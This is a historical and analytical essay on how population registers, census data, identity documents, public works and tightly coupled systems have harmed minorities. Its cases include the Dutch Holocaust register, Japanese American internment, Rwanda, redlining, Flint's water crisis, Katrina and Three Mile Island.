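The index took months to type, and the German security police did not want to wait. From January 1941 they ordered municipalities, province by province, to hand over lists of their Jewish residents, and in 1942 they demanded new lists. Jews also had to carry identity cards stamped with a large J, which exposed them at any street check.

On 27 March 1943 a resistance group that included the artist Willem Arondeus entered the Amsterdam registry in police uniforms. They sedated the guards, heaped the files on the floor and set off explosives. Sympathetic firemen delayed, then soaked the remaining papers. The attack destroyed perhaps 15 percent of the records, and the Germans executed twelve people for it that July. A forged identity card was safer if the police could no longer compare it with the original entry, so the attack probably helped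 some people already in hiding. But by then the Germans had deported roughly half of the Jews they would eventually deport, and the office that selected people for Westerbork had its own copy of the card index.

### How much the register explains

In the Netherlands, 27 percent of Jews survived the Holocaust, compared with 60 percent in Belgium and 75 percent in France. The Dutch historian J. C. H. Blom attributed much of this gap to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its almost complete population register and its identity cards. Belgians and French people had a stronger tradition of evading the authorities, so their governments' records were worse. The British historian Bob Moore largely agreed.

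Croes disagrees. He concluded that the nearly complete registration of Jews could not explain the low national survival rate, because officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere but survival varied widely within the Netherlands. He and Peter Tammes compared copies of the wartime municipal lists with a memorial book of the dead and calculated survival rates for 126,619 people in 306 municipalities. About 25 percent survived in Amsterdam, 24 percent in Rotterdam, 46 percent in the city of Utrecht and 52 percent in Enschede. Later researchers found a lower rate in five municipalities in the province of Groningen, where 111 of 1,142 Jewish residents survived, according to NL Times.

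That conclusion goes too far. A factor that is the same in every town cannot explain why towns differ, but it can still lower survival in all of them. Croes has shown only that being on the register did not doom a person.

Croes proposes instead that the security police and their Dutch helpers hunted hidden Jews with unusual ferocity. There is good evidence of this in some places. In Amsterdam, a group of fifty-four Dutch Nazis, the Henneicke Column, caught about 8,370 Jews for bounties. In the southern province of Limburg, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014), the Germans and their helpers caught about 10 percent of the Jews in hiding, roughly a third of the Amsterdam rate. However, Croes's own figures suggest that the hunt explains little of the difference between the Netherlands and Belgium.

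| | Netherlands | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 |
| Went into hiding | at least 28,000 (20%) | about 30,000 (45%) |
| Caught in hiding | at least 12,000 | at most 8,240 |
| Share of those in hiding who were caught | about 43% | about 27% |
| Survived overall | 27% | 60% |

If the police in the Netherlands had caught hidden Jews at the Belgian rate, they would have found about 7,700 of the 28,000 in hiding instead of 12,000. About 4,300 more people would have survived, raising the Dutch survival rate by only three of the thirty-three percentage points that separated the two countries. The true number of Jews caught in hiding may be several thousand higher, but the effect would still be small. Most of the gap comes from the much larger share of Dutch Jews who never went into hiding.

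A population register is most useful to persecutors when people still live at their registered addresses. From September 1942, about half of the Amsterdam Jews whom the Germans summoned for transport did not report. The police then had to fetch them, which they could do because they had the addresses, but they needed informers to find people who had gone into hiding elsewhere.

The Dutch population register was only one reason why so few Jews in the Netherlands escaped in time. In Belgium the first raids were so violent that Jews rushed into hiding, and Jewish organisations there had early links with the resistance. Dutch resistance networks mostly formed in 1943, after the Germans had deported many of the victims. Committed Nazis also had firmer control of the German administration in the Netherlands. Belgium and France had wartime files of Jews too, though less complete ones. The register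 probably made a substantial difference, but nobody has managed to separate its effect from those of the other causes.

Survival rates among Jewish refugees seem to be weak evidence that registration was important to the persecution of Jews in the Netherlands. Seltzer and Anderson reported that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and thought the best explanation was that the refugees had avoided registration. But Croes counted about 14,500 German Jews who did register, and outside Amsterdam they survived no more often than Dutch Jews. They survived more often in Amsterdam, but German Jews held posts on the Jewish Council there and could sometimes delay the deportation of people they knew.

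### The dispute over punched cards

A punched card stores each fact about a person as a hole in a fixed position, so a machine can sort and count thousands of cards by religion, occupation or district. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that the American company IBM, through its German subsidiary, knowingly supplied the machines and cards that the Nazis used to organise persecution. Black thought the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, but he argued that the machines made it faster and larger.

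The essay *What punch cards teach us about AI risk* gives a sympathetic account of Black's evidence. IBM rented out its machines instead of selling them and was the only maker of the single-use cards they required, so it had a continuing relationship with its customers. It knew where its machines were, including those in concentration camps, and recovered both the machines and the profits after the war. Its head, Thomas Watson, accepted a medal from Hitler in 1937 and returned it in 1940.

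This is good evidence that IBM profited and had reason to know what was happening, but it does not settle whether the machines increased the number of deaths. Historians who reviewed the book objected that Black had often shown that machines were present but not that anyone used them to select victims. In the Netherlands, typists made the card index that went to the deportation office by copying paper forms. Most victims of the Holocaust lived in Poland and the Soviet Union, where German forces usually found them in ghettos and small towns without using a national card index.

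Black emphasized the contrast between the Netherlands and France. He credited René Carmille, who ran the French statistical service, with deliberately failing to tabulate who was Jewish. Seltzer and Anderson, however, placed Carmille among the officials whose ambitious plans for new data had exposed Jews to further danger. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Carmille could have built a dangerous system and later refused to let the occupiers use it. The Germans arrested him for resistance work in 1944, and he died in Dachau. His sabotage cannot explain the whole difference in Jewish survival between the two countries, because France also differed from the Netherlands in its terrain, borders and government, and the Vichy regime resisted the deportation of French-born Jews more than that of immigrants.

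### The US census and Japanese Americans

The United States had no population register in 1941, but it had just completed a census that recorded everyone's race. The government had promised to keep the answers confidential. Before the 1910 census, President Taft had announced that nobody could be harmed by answering. Officials broke that promise within a decade by using individual answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the First World War draft, arguing that a presidential proclamation did not have the force of law. In 1929 Congress made the promise law, limiting the answers to statistical purposes and forbidding their use "to the detriment of the person or persons" they described.

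For a while, the statute kept individual census records confidential. Anderson and Seltzer recount in *Discussion* that in 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed opening these records to investigators, after the Census Bureau had repeatedly turned down the FBI. The bureau's director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition, and the administration dropped the plan. Early in 1941, the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working to change the law within days of his appointment. A bill to change it passed the Senate that summer but stalled in the House.

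Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau published the first of several sets of tables on people of Japanese ancestry. In January it gave the military counts for each census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. On 19 February 1942 President Roosevelt signed the order that allowed the army to remove people from the West Coast, and later that month the bureau sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. By August the army had removed about 110,000 people, many of them American citizens, and was holding them in camps.

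At Capt's suggestion, Congress added a section to the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 that let the Secretary of Commerce give any census record to any government agency that requested it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". The section lapsed in 1947, and the 1929 rules applied again.

For decades the U.S. Census Bureau insisted that it had never handed over the names of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* describes how Seltzer and Anderson disproved this in 2007. They found no record of the disclosure in the bureau's files, but the Commerce Department's chief clerk had kept copies of the correspondence. On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for the name and location of every person of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau complied within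 seven days, with a list of 76 people, according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*. The Secret Service justified the request by citing a threat against Roosevelt, but the man who had made it was in hospital with schizophrenia. Fordham University, Seltzer's employer, pointed out that the disclosure was legal because Congress had already suspended the confidentiality of census data.

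Seltzer thought that such a quick reply suggested a well-established routine. That is plausible, but he and Anderson found no similar list for the West Coast, where most Japanese Americans had lived. The known lists of names therefore did less harm than the block counts. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau, told LAist in *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the counts identified nobody but showed which blocks had the most Japanese Americans. The bureau had begun to provide small-area counts while the 1929 law was fully in force, so the army would still have had much of what it wanted if Congress had left the law alone.

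### South African passes and Rwandan identity cards

South Africa's government created records in order to control people, whereas the Netherlands and the United States repurposed existing ones. The Population Registration Act of 1950 assigned every resident to a race, and F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, later called it the system's "cornerstone". A 1952 law required Black South Africans over sixteen to carry a reference book with a photograph, an employer's signature and any permission to live in a city. Without that permission, they could usually stay in an urban area for only 72 hours. The sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests or prosecutions under pass laws and related controls between 1916 and 1984. In March 1960, police fired on a crowd protesting against passes at Sharpeville and killed 69 people by the official count. The government did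 not repeal the pass laws until 1986.

In Rwanda, the ethnic categories were partly a product of registration. Belgian administrators in the 1930s registered people as Hutu or Tutsi, which fixed a division that had been less definite. The identity cards and the register remained in use after independence in 1962. Until 1994, local offices sent the capital monthly reports that gave each area's population by ethnicity and named the people who had moved in or out.

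Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 people, mostly Tutsi, and many estimates are nearer 800,000. Militias stopped travellers at roadblocks, demanded their identity cards and killed those marked as Tutsi. Travellers without a card were also in danger. The cards mattered most against strangers, because killers in the villages often knew their victims. Seltzer and Anderson considered it established that the organisers used the population register to plan the killing, but noted that nobody had yet worked out the register's role in detail. President Habyarimana had announced in 1990 that new cards would leave out ethnicity, but his government had not issued them when the genocide began.

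### Scott's four conditions

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott asked why ambitious state schemes had ended in catastrophe. His main examples were plans to improve life, such as Soviet collective farming and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. He thought that the worst disasters required four conditions together:

- The state has simplified society into records and categories that officials can read and act on. Scott called this legibility.
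- Its leaders have an excessive confidence that they can redesign society scientifically, which he called high modernism.
- The state is authoritarian, and is willing and able to impose the design by force.
- Civil society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

On Scott's account, a register is dangerous mainly in combination with the other conditions. Scott reproduced a 1941 map by Amsterdam's statistical office on which each dot stood for ten Jews. He observed that officials could have used the same information to feed those people. The occupied Netherlands had detailed records, a dictatorship and a population that had just lost a war. Nazi racial doctrine fits the condition about ideology less well, because the Nazis aimed to destroy their victims, whereas most of the planners Scott described thought they were helping people.

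Scott's theory has more trouble explaining the American case. In 1942 the United States had elections, a free press and independent courts, yet it imprisoned people of Japanese ancestry because of that ancestry. Scott could reply that he was explaining the worst disasters and that the American camps were not death camps. But legibility, fear and a minority with few political allies were enough for a grave injustice, so Scott's list does not show that people's records are safe in a democracy.

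### Safeguards after a government turns hostile

Legal confidentiality was the safeguard that failed most plainly. The American census statute of 1929 withstood requests from individual agencies for about a decade, until Congress suspended it in one section of a long wartime bill. The law later became stronger. Margo Anderson notes in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (2022) that in 1976 Congress removed most of the remaining powers to release individual answers, though a future Congress could restore them. Counts for small areas remained unprotected after the war. In 2004 it became known that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code. The bureau replied that the figures were already public, which was also true of some of the wartime tables.

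Courts offered little protection. The US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in December 1944, by six votes to three. On the same day it ruled that the government could not keep holding a citizen whose loyalty it did not dispute, but by then people had spent more than two years in the camps. Congress apologised and paid compensation in 1988. The Dutch Supreme Court did not protest even when the Germans removed its own president, Lodewijk Visser, for being Jewish.

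Not recording religion or ethnicity at all is a more robust safeguard, because officials cannot hand over what nobody wrote down. Soon after the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the register and the census. In 1978 France passed a law that restricted computer files on people's racial origins, opinions or religion. One drawback is that minorities often want governments to count them so that they can prove discrimination. Leaving out a category also only makes persecution slower and less accurate, since a determined state can still collect the information or infer it from other data. The German order of 1941 included a new question about grandparents, and people answered it. In Sri Lanka in 1983, rioters apparently used lists drawn from voting and tax records to find Tamil homes and businesses.

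Statisticians can also make records less useful to the police. A sample survey leaves most people out, and swapping some answers between records makes any single record unreliable. In one survey, researchers kept names and answers in separate files and stored the key that linked them in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not reach it and an occupying army could not have seized it. This method would not suit a population register, because clerks need to match names with addresses every day.

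Destroying records works only if someone does it early and finds every copy. When a congressional committee threatened in the 1920s to subpoena companies' answers, Ethelbert Stewart, the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, reportedly replied, "You do, and I'll burn them first." Stewart had the files in his own office, whereas the Amsterdam resisters had to disguise themselves as policemen to reach the records, and duplicates already existed elsewhere. After the war, the Dutch government ordered municipalities to send in the cards marked with a J so that they could be destroyed, but town halls still held enough copies of the wartime lists for Croes and Tammes to trace most of the people on them sixty years later. Routine deletion in peacetime would have been safer than either attempt, because people have less time to copy a file that clerks erase on schedule.

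**Refusal by officials** sometimes saved lives even under occupation. In the province of Utrecht, the Germans left most of the search for hidden Jews to a loosely supervised group of Dutch detectives, who let many of them go, sometimes in return for money. About half of the province's Jews survived. Across the larger Dutch municipalities, a smaller share of Jews survived where more policemen had sided with the Germans, while having a pro-German mayor made no clear difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that survival depended more on the police who made the arrests than on the mayors.

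Refusal by senior officials was easier to overcome. Austin protected the census until the administration replaced him with a successor who was eager to cooperate. An official's refusal can block a policy only if the government cannot find someone else to do the job, so some writers fear that AI could do the work of reluctant clerks and police. Suppliers can also refuse, but their customers may go elsewhere. In 1970 two employees of the American company Polaroid, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered that South Africa was using its instant cameras to take the photographs for pass books. They organised a boycott, and Polaroid withdrew from the country in 1977, but the government went on issuing the books for another nine years.

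## Public works that harmed minority neighbourhoods

A road, pipe or floodwall keeps affecting people after its builders have retired, whereas a pass law works only while officials enforce it. A decision to build public works in a way that disadvantages a minority can therefore outlast everyone who made it. If the works fail, the people with the least political power may have the worst system and the least chance of being heard when they complain, which makes the failure part of their oppression.

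### Robert Moses's low bridges

In a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people can build political decisions into physical things. His best-known example was some 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, built under Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s. According to Winner, Moses made the bridges too low for buses because he wanted to keep poor and Black people, who seldom owned cars, away from his parks and beaches.

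Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traced it to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro about the instruction to build the bridges low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled noticing the bridges while driving along a parkway decades later, and measuring one. Only Shapiro's account is direct evidence of what Moses wanted, because Koppelman inferred the motive from the height.

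Joerges's main objection is that the rules already barred buses and lorries from nearly every parkway in the United States. Parkways began as long, narrow parks for pleasure driving, and he knew of only one that admitted buses. Moses could hardly have let buses in even if his bridges had been higher, and raising them would have cost a great deal. People could also reach Long Island's beaches by other roads.

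These points weaken Winner's story less than they first seem to. A ban on buses keeps out people without cars just as a low bridge does, so the ban does not make the parkways neutral. Joerges also reports that Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, the park he cared about most. In 1951 Moses wrote that the fare to the beach led low-income families to go to overcrowded Coney Island instead. The bridges may have been unusually low after all. The urban historian Thomas Campanella measured them in 2017 and reported that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway were about a foot lower on average than those on older parkways north of the city. This supports Shapiro's account, though it cannot show why Moses wanted them low.

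Joerges accepted that Moses was a "structural racist", like most of the East Coast establishment of his time. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account. He argues that the power of a built thing comes from whoever has the authority to decide who may use it, and hardly ever from its shape. This is often true, but a decision is harder to reverse once it has been built. A legislature can repeal a ban on buses in a day, while replacing 200 bridges would take years and a large budget. A weaker form of Winner's argument therefore still holds, which is that a built thing can keep a political decision in force after people would otherwise have reversed it, whether or not anyone can prove what the builder intended.

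### Mortgage maps of the 1930s

Redlining is the practice of refusing people loans because of the neighbourhood they live in. The name probably comes from maps by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that refinanced mortgages during the Great Depression. Between 1935 and 1940 it mapped more than 200 cities and graded each neighbourhood's lending risk from A to D, colouring D areas red. Race often determined the grade. According to HOLC's notes, one part of Tacoma, Washington, might have received a C instead of a D if Black and foreign families had not lived there.

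Red (D-grade) areas did badly in later decades, but many were already poor and might have done badly without the maps. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, therefore compared people who lived within a quarter of a mile of a boundary, on either side, using maps of 149 cities and census records from 1910 to 2010. But even these close neighbours differed, because appraisers had often drawn the line where the population already changed. In 1930, before the maps existed, the Black share of residents was 6.2 percentage points higher on the future D side than on the future C side.

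To allow for this, they laid a grid over each city and used the grid lines that did not coincide with a HOLC boundary as a comparison group. Lines that resembled real boundaries counted for more. If *p* is the estimated probability that a line with a given history from 1910 to 1930 would be a HOLC boundary, its weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). The estimated effect of the maps in year *t* is then:

effect = (*H*ₜ − *H*₁₉₃₀) − (*G*ₜ − *G*₁₉₃₀)

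Here *H* is the gap in the Black share across HOLC boundaries, and *G* is the gap across the weighted grid lines. By 1970 *H* had risen from 6.2 to 11.3 percentage points, and *G* had fallen from 5.3 to −0.7. The effect was therefore 5.1 − (−6.0), or 11.1 points. By 2010 it had shrunk to about 2 points.

More than half of the 1970 estimate comes from gaps that closed along the grid lines, and the rest from gaps that widened along HOLC boundaries. This calls for caution, because the weighting favours grid lines that happened to have a large gap in 1930, and unusually large gaps tend to shrink anyway. But Aaronson and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, which used HOLC boundaries that appraisers had apparently drawn for convenience, for example along a main road to close off a shape. The gap across these boundaries grew from 0.7 points in 1930 to 9.1 in 1970.

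Home ownership and house prices also fell behind on the lower-graded side, including along boundaries between B and C areas, where hardly any Black people had lived before the maps. For whole neighbourhoods, Aaronson and colleagues estimated that the maps could account for less than half of the gap between C and D areas: 15 to 30 percent of the difference in the Black share of the population and in home ownership from 1950 to 1980, and 40 percent of the difference in house values.

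Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, doubt that the maps guided federal lending at all, because the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) had made 90 percent of its loans before it began mapping. They instead blame redlining on the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured private mortgages from 1934, making them cheaper. By 1940 it insured 13 percent of the country's outstanding home mortgage debt.

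The FHA did not publish where its loans went or the race of its borrowers, and it reportedly destroyed its own risk maps after a lawsuit in 1969. But counties keep land records so that a buyer can check whether a house carries a mortgage. Fishback and colleagues used these records to find more than 16,000 loans in three cities, then looked up the borrowers in the census.

| City | Black share of home owners, 1930 | Black share of HOLC borrowers | FHA-insured loans found | Known Black borrowers among them |
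|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 4% | about 10% | 3,540 | 25 |
| Peoria | 1.5% | 1.3% | 556 | 0 |
| Greensboro | 22.9% | 21.5% | 238 | 1 |

The researchers could match only 66 to 78 percent of the FHA borrowers, so they may have missed a few Black borrowers, but too few to change the overall finding. The FHA avoided the same districts before and after HOLC finished its maps of these cities in 1937 or 1938. Its manuals advised against insuring loans in areas that were racially mixed or might become so. Segregation evidently mattered to the FHA even when it insured Black owners, since 11 of the 25 Black borrowers in Baltimore lived in Morgan Park, a prosperous neighbourhood whose deeds barred white residents.

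Both sets of findings could be right if the two agencies often drew their lines along the same streets. In Chicago, where a comparable FHA map survives, about 82 percent of people lived in areas that both agencies graded the same. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their estimates include any effect of the FHA's decisions where the boundaries coincide.

One of their results is harder to explain this way. HOLC mapped only cities of at least 40,000 people. Between 1930 and 1980, the average home ownership rate rose from 48 to 55 percent in 27 mapped cities just above that limit, and from 46 to 58 percent in 26 unmapped cities just below it. The FHA's programme was national, so it should not have favoured the smaller cities so sharply. This suggests that the HOLC maps had some effect of their own, but 53 small cities are weak evidence, and historians have found little sign that private lenders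 saw the maps.

On balance, federal policy deepened segregation. The FHA probably contributed more than the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), though neither agency started it. NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021) reports that the HOLC's maps entrenched patterns that already existed. Congress banned discrimination in housing in 1968, and in 1975 it made most lenders disclose where they issued mortgages, which let residents check what the FHA had kept from them.

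### Flint's change of water

Flint, Michigan, was the birthplace of General Motors. As factories closed and white families left for the suburbs, its population fell from nearly 200,000 in 1960 to about 100,000. Most of the remaining residents were Black, and around 40 percent were poor. They had to pay for a water system built for twice as many people.

In 2011 the state put Flint under an emergency manager, an official appointed by the governor to run an insolvent city, with the power to overrule its elected mayor and council. Michigan's voters repealed the emergency manager law in November 2012. The legislature passed a similar law the following month and included spending in it, which protected it from another referendum under the state constitution. As a result, the council that Flint's residents elected had little control over their water for several years.

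Flint had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit since 1967. To save money, officials decided to join a new regional pipeline, and Flint's emergency manager chose to draw water from the Flint River until the pipeline was ready. The city council had voted to join the pipeline but had not voted to use the river. Flint switched to river water on 25 April 2014, while the suburbs stayed on Detroit's water. Flint's Black residents no longer shared water mains with their white neighbours in the suburbs, an arrangement that Troesken credited with protecting Black residents a century earlier.

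Many Flint houses had lead service lines, the pipes that join a house to the main. Detroit had treated its water with orthophosphate, which forms a mineral coating inside pipes and keeps lead out of the water. Flint's treatment plant added none. The river water also contained more chloride, which speeds up corrosion. Federal rules required a city of Flint's size to control corrosion, but the state's Department of Environmental Quality told the plant it could first monitor the water for two six-month periods. The old coating broke down and lead entered the water. Iron mains also rusted, which turned the water brown and used up the chlorine meant to kill bacteria. About 90 people in the area caught Legionnaires' disease in 2014 and 2015, and at least 12 died. Many researchers blame the change of water for much of the outbreak.

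Residents complained almost at once about rashes and the water's colour and smell. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding parts, but households could not easily stop using it. In March 2015 the council voted seven to one to return to Detroit's water, but the emergency manager, Gerald Ambrose, called the vote "incomprehensible" and refused. At the time, the state government was also using software that wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud.

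Official monitoring should have caught the lead in Flint's water. Under the federal rule, a city must act if more than a tenth of its samples contain over 15 parts per billion. In the first half of 2015 Flint collected 71 samples, more than a tenth of which exceeded the limit. The state regulator judging whether the water was safe had also approved the switch to that supply. Its officials had two high results removed, and the city passed. One of the two came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, whose tap water had contained 104 parts per billion in February. The city had also told residents to run their taps before taking a sample, which washes lead out of the pipe, and it could not show that it had tested the houses with lead service lines.

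Walters contacted Miguel Del Toral, a water specialist at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who found that the plant was not controlling corrosion. He warned his superiors in a June 2015 memo. After the memo leaked, a state spokesman told residents that anyone worried about lead could "relax". Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, then sent sampling kits to Flint, and residents collected water from about 270 homes. A tenth of these samples contained roughly 27 parts per billion of lead or more.

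Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's Hurley Medical Center, and three colleagues compared blood lead levels in children under five before and after the city switched its water source. They used tests from January to mid-September 2013 and the same months of 2015, because blood lead usually rises in summer. They counted a level as elevated at 5 micrograms per decilitre or more. They published the results in 2016 in *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children Associated With the Flint Drinking Water Crisis*.

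| Children under five | Elevated in 2013 | Elevated in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All of Flint | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Flint wards with the most lead in the water | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Outside Flint | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The change outside Flint was small enough to be chance. The increase was also greatest where the water was worst, as one would expect if the water had caused it. But the sample had only about 740 Flint children in each period, so the city-wide percentages represent roughly 18 children before and 36 after. Doctors also test mainly the children they think are at risk.

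The state already held blood test results for all of Flint. One of its analysts had noticed that blood lead levels rose in the summer of 2014, but colleagues attributed the rise to the season. When Hanna-Attisha announced her findings in September 2015, officials disputed them, then rechecked their data and confirmed the increase within about a week. Flint returned to Detroit's water on 16 October.

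Later researchers agreed that blood lead had risen but disagreed about how much this mattered. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that a child's odds of an elevated level were 46 percent higher during the early months on river water. In 2018, Hernán Gómez and colleagues published a less alarming analysis of eleven years of tests. They found that the share of children with elevated levels had fallen from 11.8 percent in 2006 to 3.2 percent in 2016, and that the average level had risen only from 1.19 to 1.30 micrograms per decilitre between 2014 and 2015. Gómez argued that calling the children "poisoned" was wrong and hurtful to them.

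That is a fair correction to some of the press coverage, but it understates the harm. Lead leaves the blood within weeks, so a test can miss an earlier peak. Doctors also seldom tested bottle-fed infants, who drank the most tap water for their size. In 2024 Sam Trejo and colleagues reported that Flint pupils' mathematics scores fell after the crisis and that more children, especially boys, were classified as having special needs. Children in homes with lead pipes did no worse than children in homes with copper pipes, so lead is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Stress and disruption may have contributed. The research on children's lead levels does not cover the deaths from Legionnaires' disease.

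Flint residents obtained most of their remedies through civil courts. In November 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $626 million, of which the state was to pay $600 million. Nearly 80 percent was for people who had been children during the water crisis. Claims were reviewed so slowly that residents were still waiting for payment in mid-2025. A separate 2017 settlement required the city to replace its lead pipes within three years. The city repeatedly missed the deadline, and in 2024 a judge held it in contempt. In July 2025 the state reported that the work was complete, with nearly 11,000 lead pipes replaced. Criminal cases against the former governor, Rick Snyder, and other officials collapsed after Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that prosecutors had used an invalid procedure to indict them.

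### New Orleans in 2005

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and about 80 percent of New Orleans flooded. Engineers from Louisiana State University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that walls along two drainage canals had given way before the water reached the top. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed the city's main flood defences, had initially suggested that the water simply flowed over them, as it did in some places. Investigators worked out when each wall broke partly from residents' accounts and stopped clocks in flooded houses.

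The canal walls were thin concrete panels on steel sheets driven into an earth bank. The rising water pushed the wall back slightly and opened a gap between the wall and the bank on the canal side. Water filled the gap and pressed against the buried part of the wall until the bank slid on the soft soil underneath. Corps engineers had seen such a gap open in a field test in 1985, but the designers did not allow for it. Months before the storm, residents near one canal had complained of water in their yards, but the utility that received the complaints did not alert the people responsible for the wall. In 2006 the Corps accepted that its design had failed.

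That canal flooded Lakeview, a mostly white and fairly prosperous district, so the bad floodwall harmed white residents too. But the sociologist John Logan found that across the region, Black people made up 46 percent of the population in damaged areas and 26 percent elsewhere. More than a quarter of New Orleans households had no car, and Black households were far more likely than white ones to be without one. The city had no adequate plan to evacuate these households. Joan Brunkard and colleagues calculated that Black adults in the city died at 1.7 to 4 times the rate of white adults, depending on age.

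The courts gave flooded residents little help. A 1928 law protects the federal government from claims for damage caused by flood-control works, so a judge who severely criticised the Corps still had to dismiss the claims over the canal walls. Voters achieved somewhat more in 2006, when they merged the area's local levee boards, which had been criticised for patronage and weak inspections, into regional boards that had to include people with relevant expertise.

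Black residents also returned more slowly. Elizabeth Fussell and colleagues found that this difference persisted among people of similar income and education but disappeared after accounting for housing damage. Louisiana's Road Home programme then based its repair grants on the cost of repairs or the value of the house before the storm, whichever was lower. If two houses each needed $130,000 of work, and one had been worth $180,000 and the other $80,000, the first owner's grant would start from $130,000 and the second's from $80,000. Houses in Black neighbourhoods were typically worth less, so whatever had held down their value, including the refusal of loans, also reduced their owners' grants. Fair-housing groups and Black home owners sued in 2008, and the government settled in 2011 by offering about $62 million in further grants.

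## Accidents in tightly linked and automated systems since 1965

Engineers could trace the failures in Flint and New Orleans to a missing chemical and a badly designed wall. For most of the twentieth century, accident investigators looked for causes like these, either a faulty part or a careless person. Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, claimed in 1931 that unsafe acts by people caused 88 percent of industrial accidents. He relied largely on reports from supervisors, who had an obvious reason to blame workers. Car makers likewise blamed crashes on reckless drivers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) credits Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* with recasting car safety as a responsibility shared across society. Over the following decades, sociologists and engineers studied accidents in which most of the parts had worked, and came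 to think they had to examine the whole system, including its managers and regulators.

### Three Mile Island and Charles Perrow

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left their valves closed. The reactor overheated, and a relief valve opened as designed to let out pressure, but then stuck open. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Steam in the reactor pushed water up into the tank where the operators measured the level, so they thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped from the building.

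The sociologist Charles Perrow drew on this case in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to disaster. In what Perrow called a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, the links between parts are so direct and fast that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow sorted industries and institutions by both properties.

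| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, predictable interactions | Post offices, most factories | Dams, power grids |
| Complex interactions | Universities, mines | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |

Perrow used the term "normal accident" for an accident caused by the combination of complexity and tight coupling in a system, rather than by one bad part or person. The term does not imply that such accidents are common. He thought better management could not remove the risk, because operators must be able to improvise when a system is complex, but everyone must follow a central plan when it is tightly coupled. He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

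The practical importance of an accident being "inevitable" depends on how many systems there are and how long they run. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of at least one accident in *n* plant-years is 1 − 0.9999*ⁿ*. Over 30 years, that is 0.3 percent for one plant and 70 percent for 400 plants. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites a reply to Perrow by Shrivastava and colleagues that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident would probably come after the system has retired. This may reassure the owner of one plant, but it offers little reassurance to a country with hundreds.

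Critics also doubt that Three Mile Island was a normal accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the water level in the same way. They found the open valve in about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins therefore considered the accident a fairly ordinary failure of management. He was right that people could have prevented it, but Perrow's two properties still explain why the operators could not understand what was happening once it began.

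### High-reliability organisations and nuclear weapons

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid to learn why some organisations with dangerous technology rarely had accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises the habits researchers found in these high-reliability organisations. Staff investigate near misses closely and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek out colleagues who might interpret an event differently. A small group keeps watch over the whole operation, teams practise improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and stop work.

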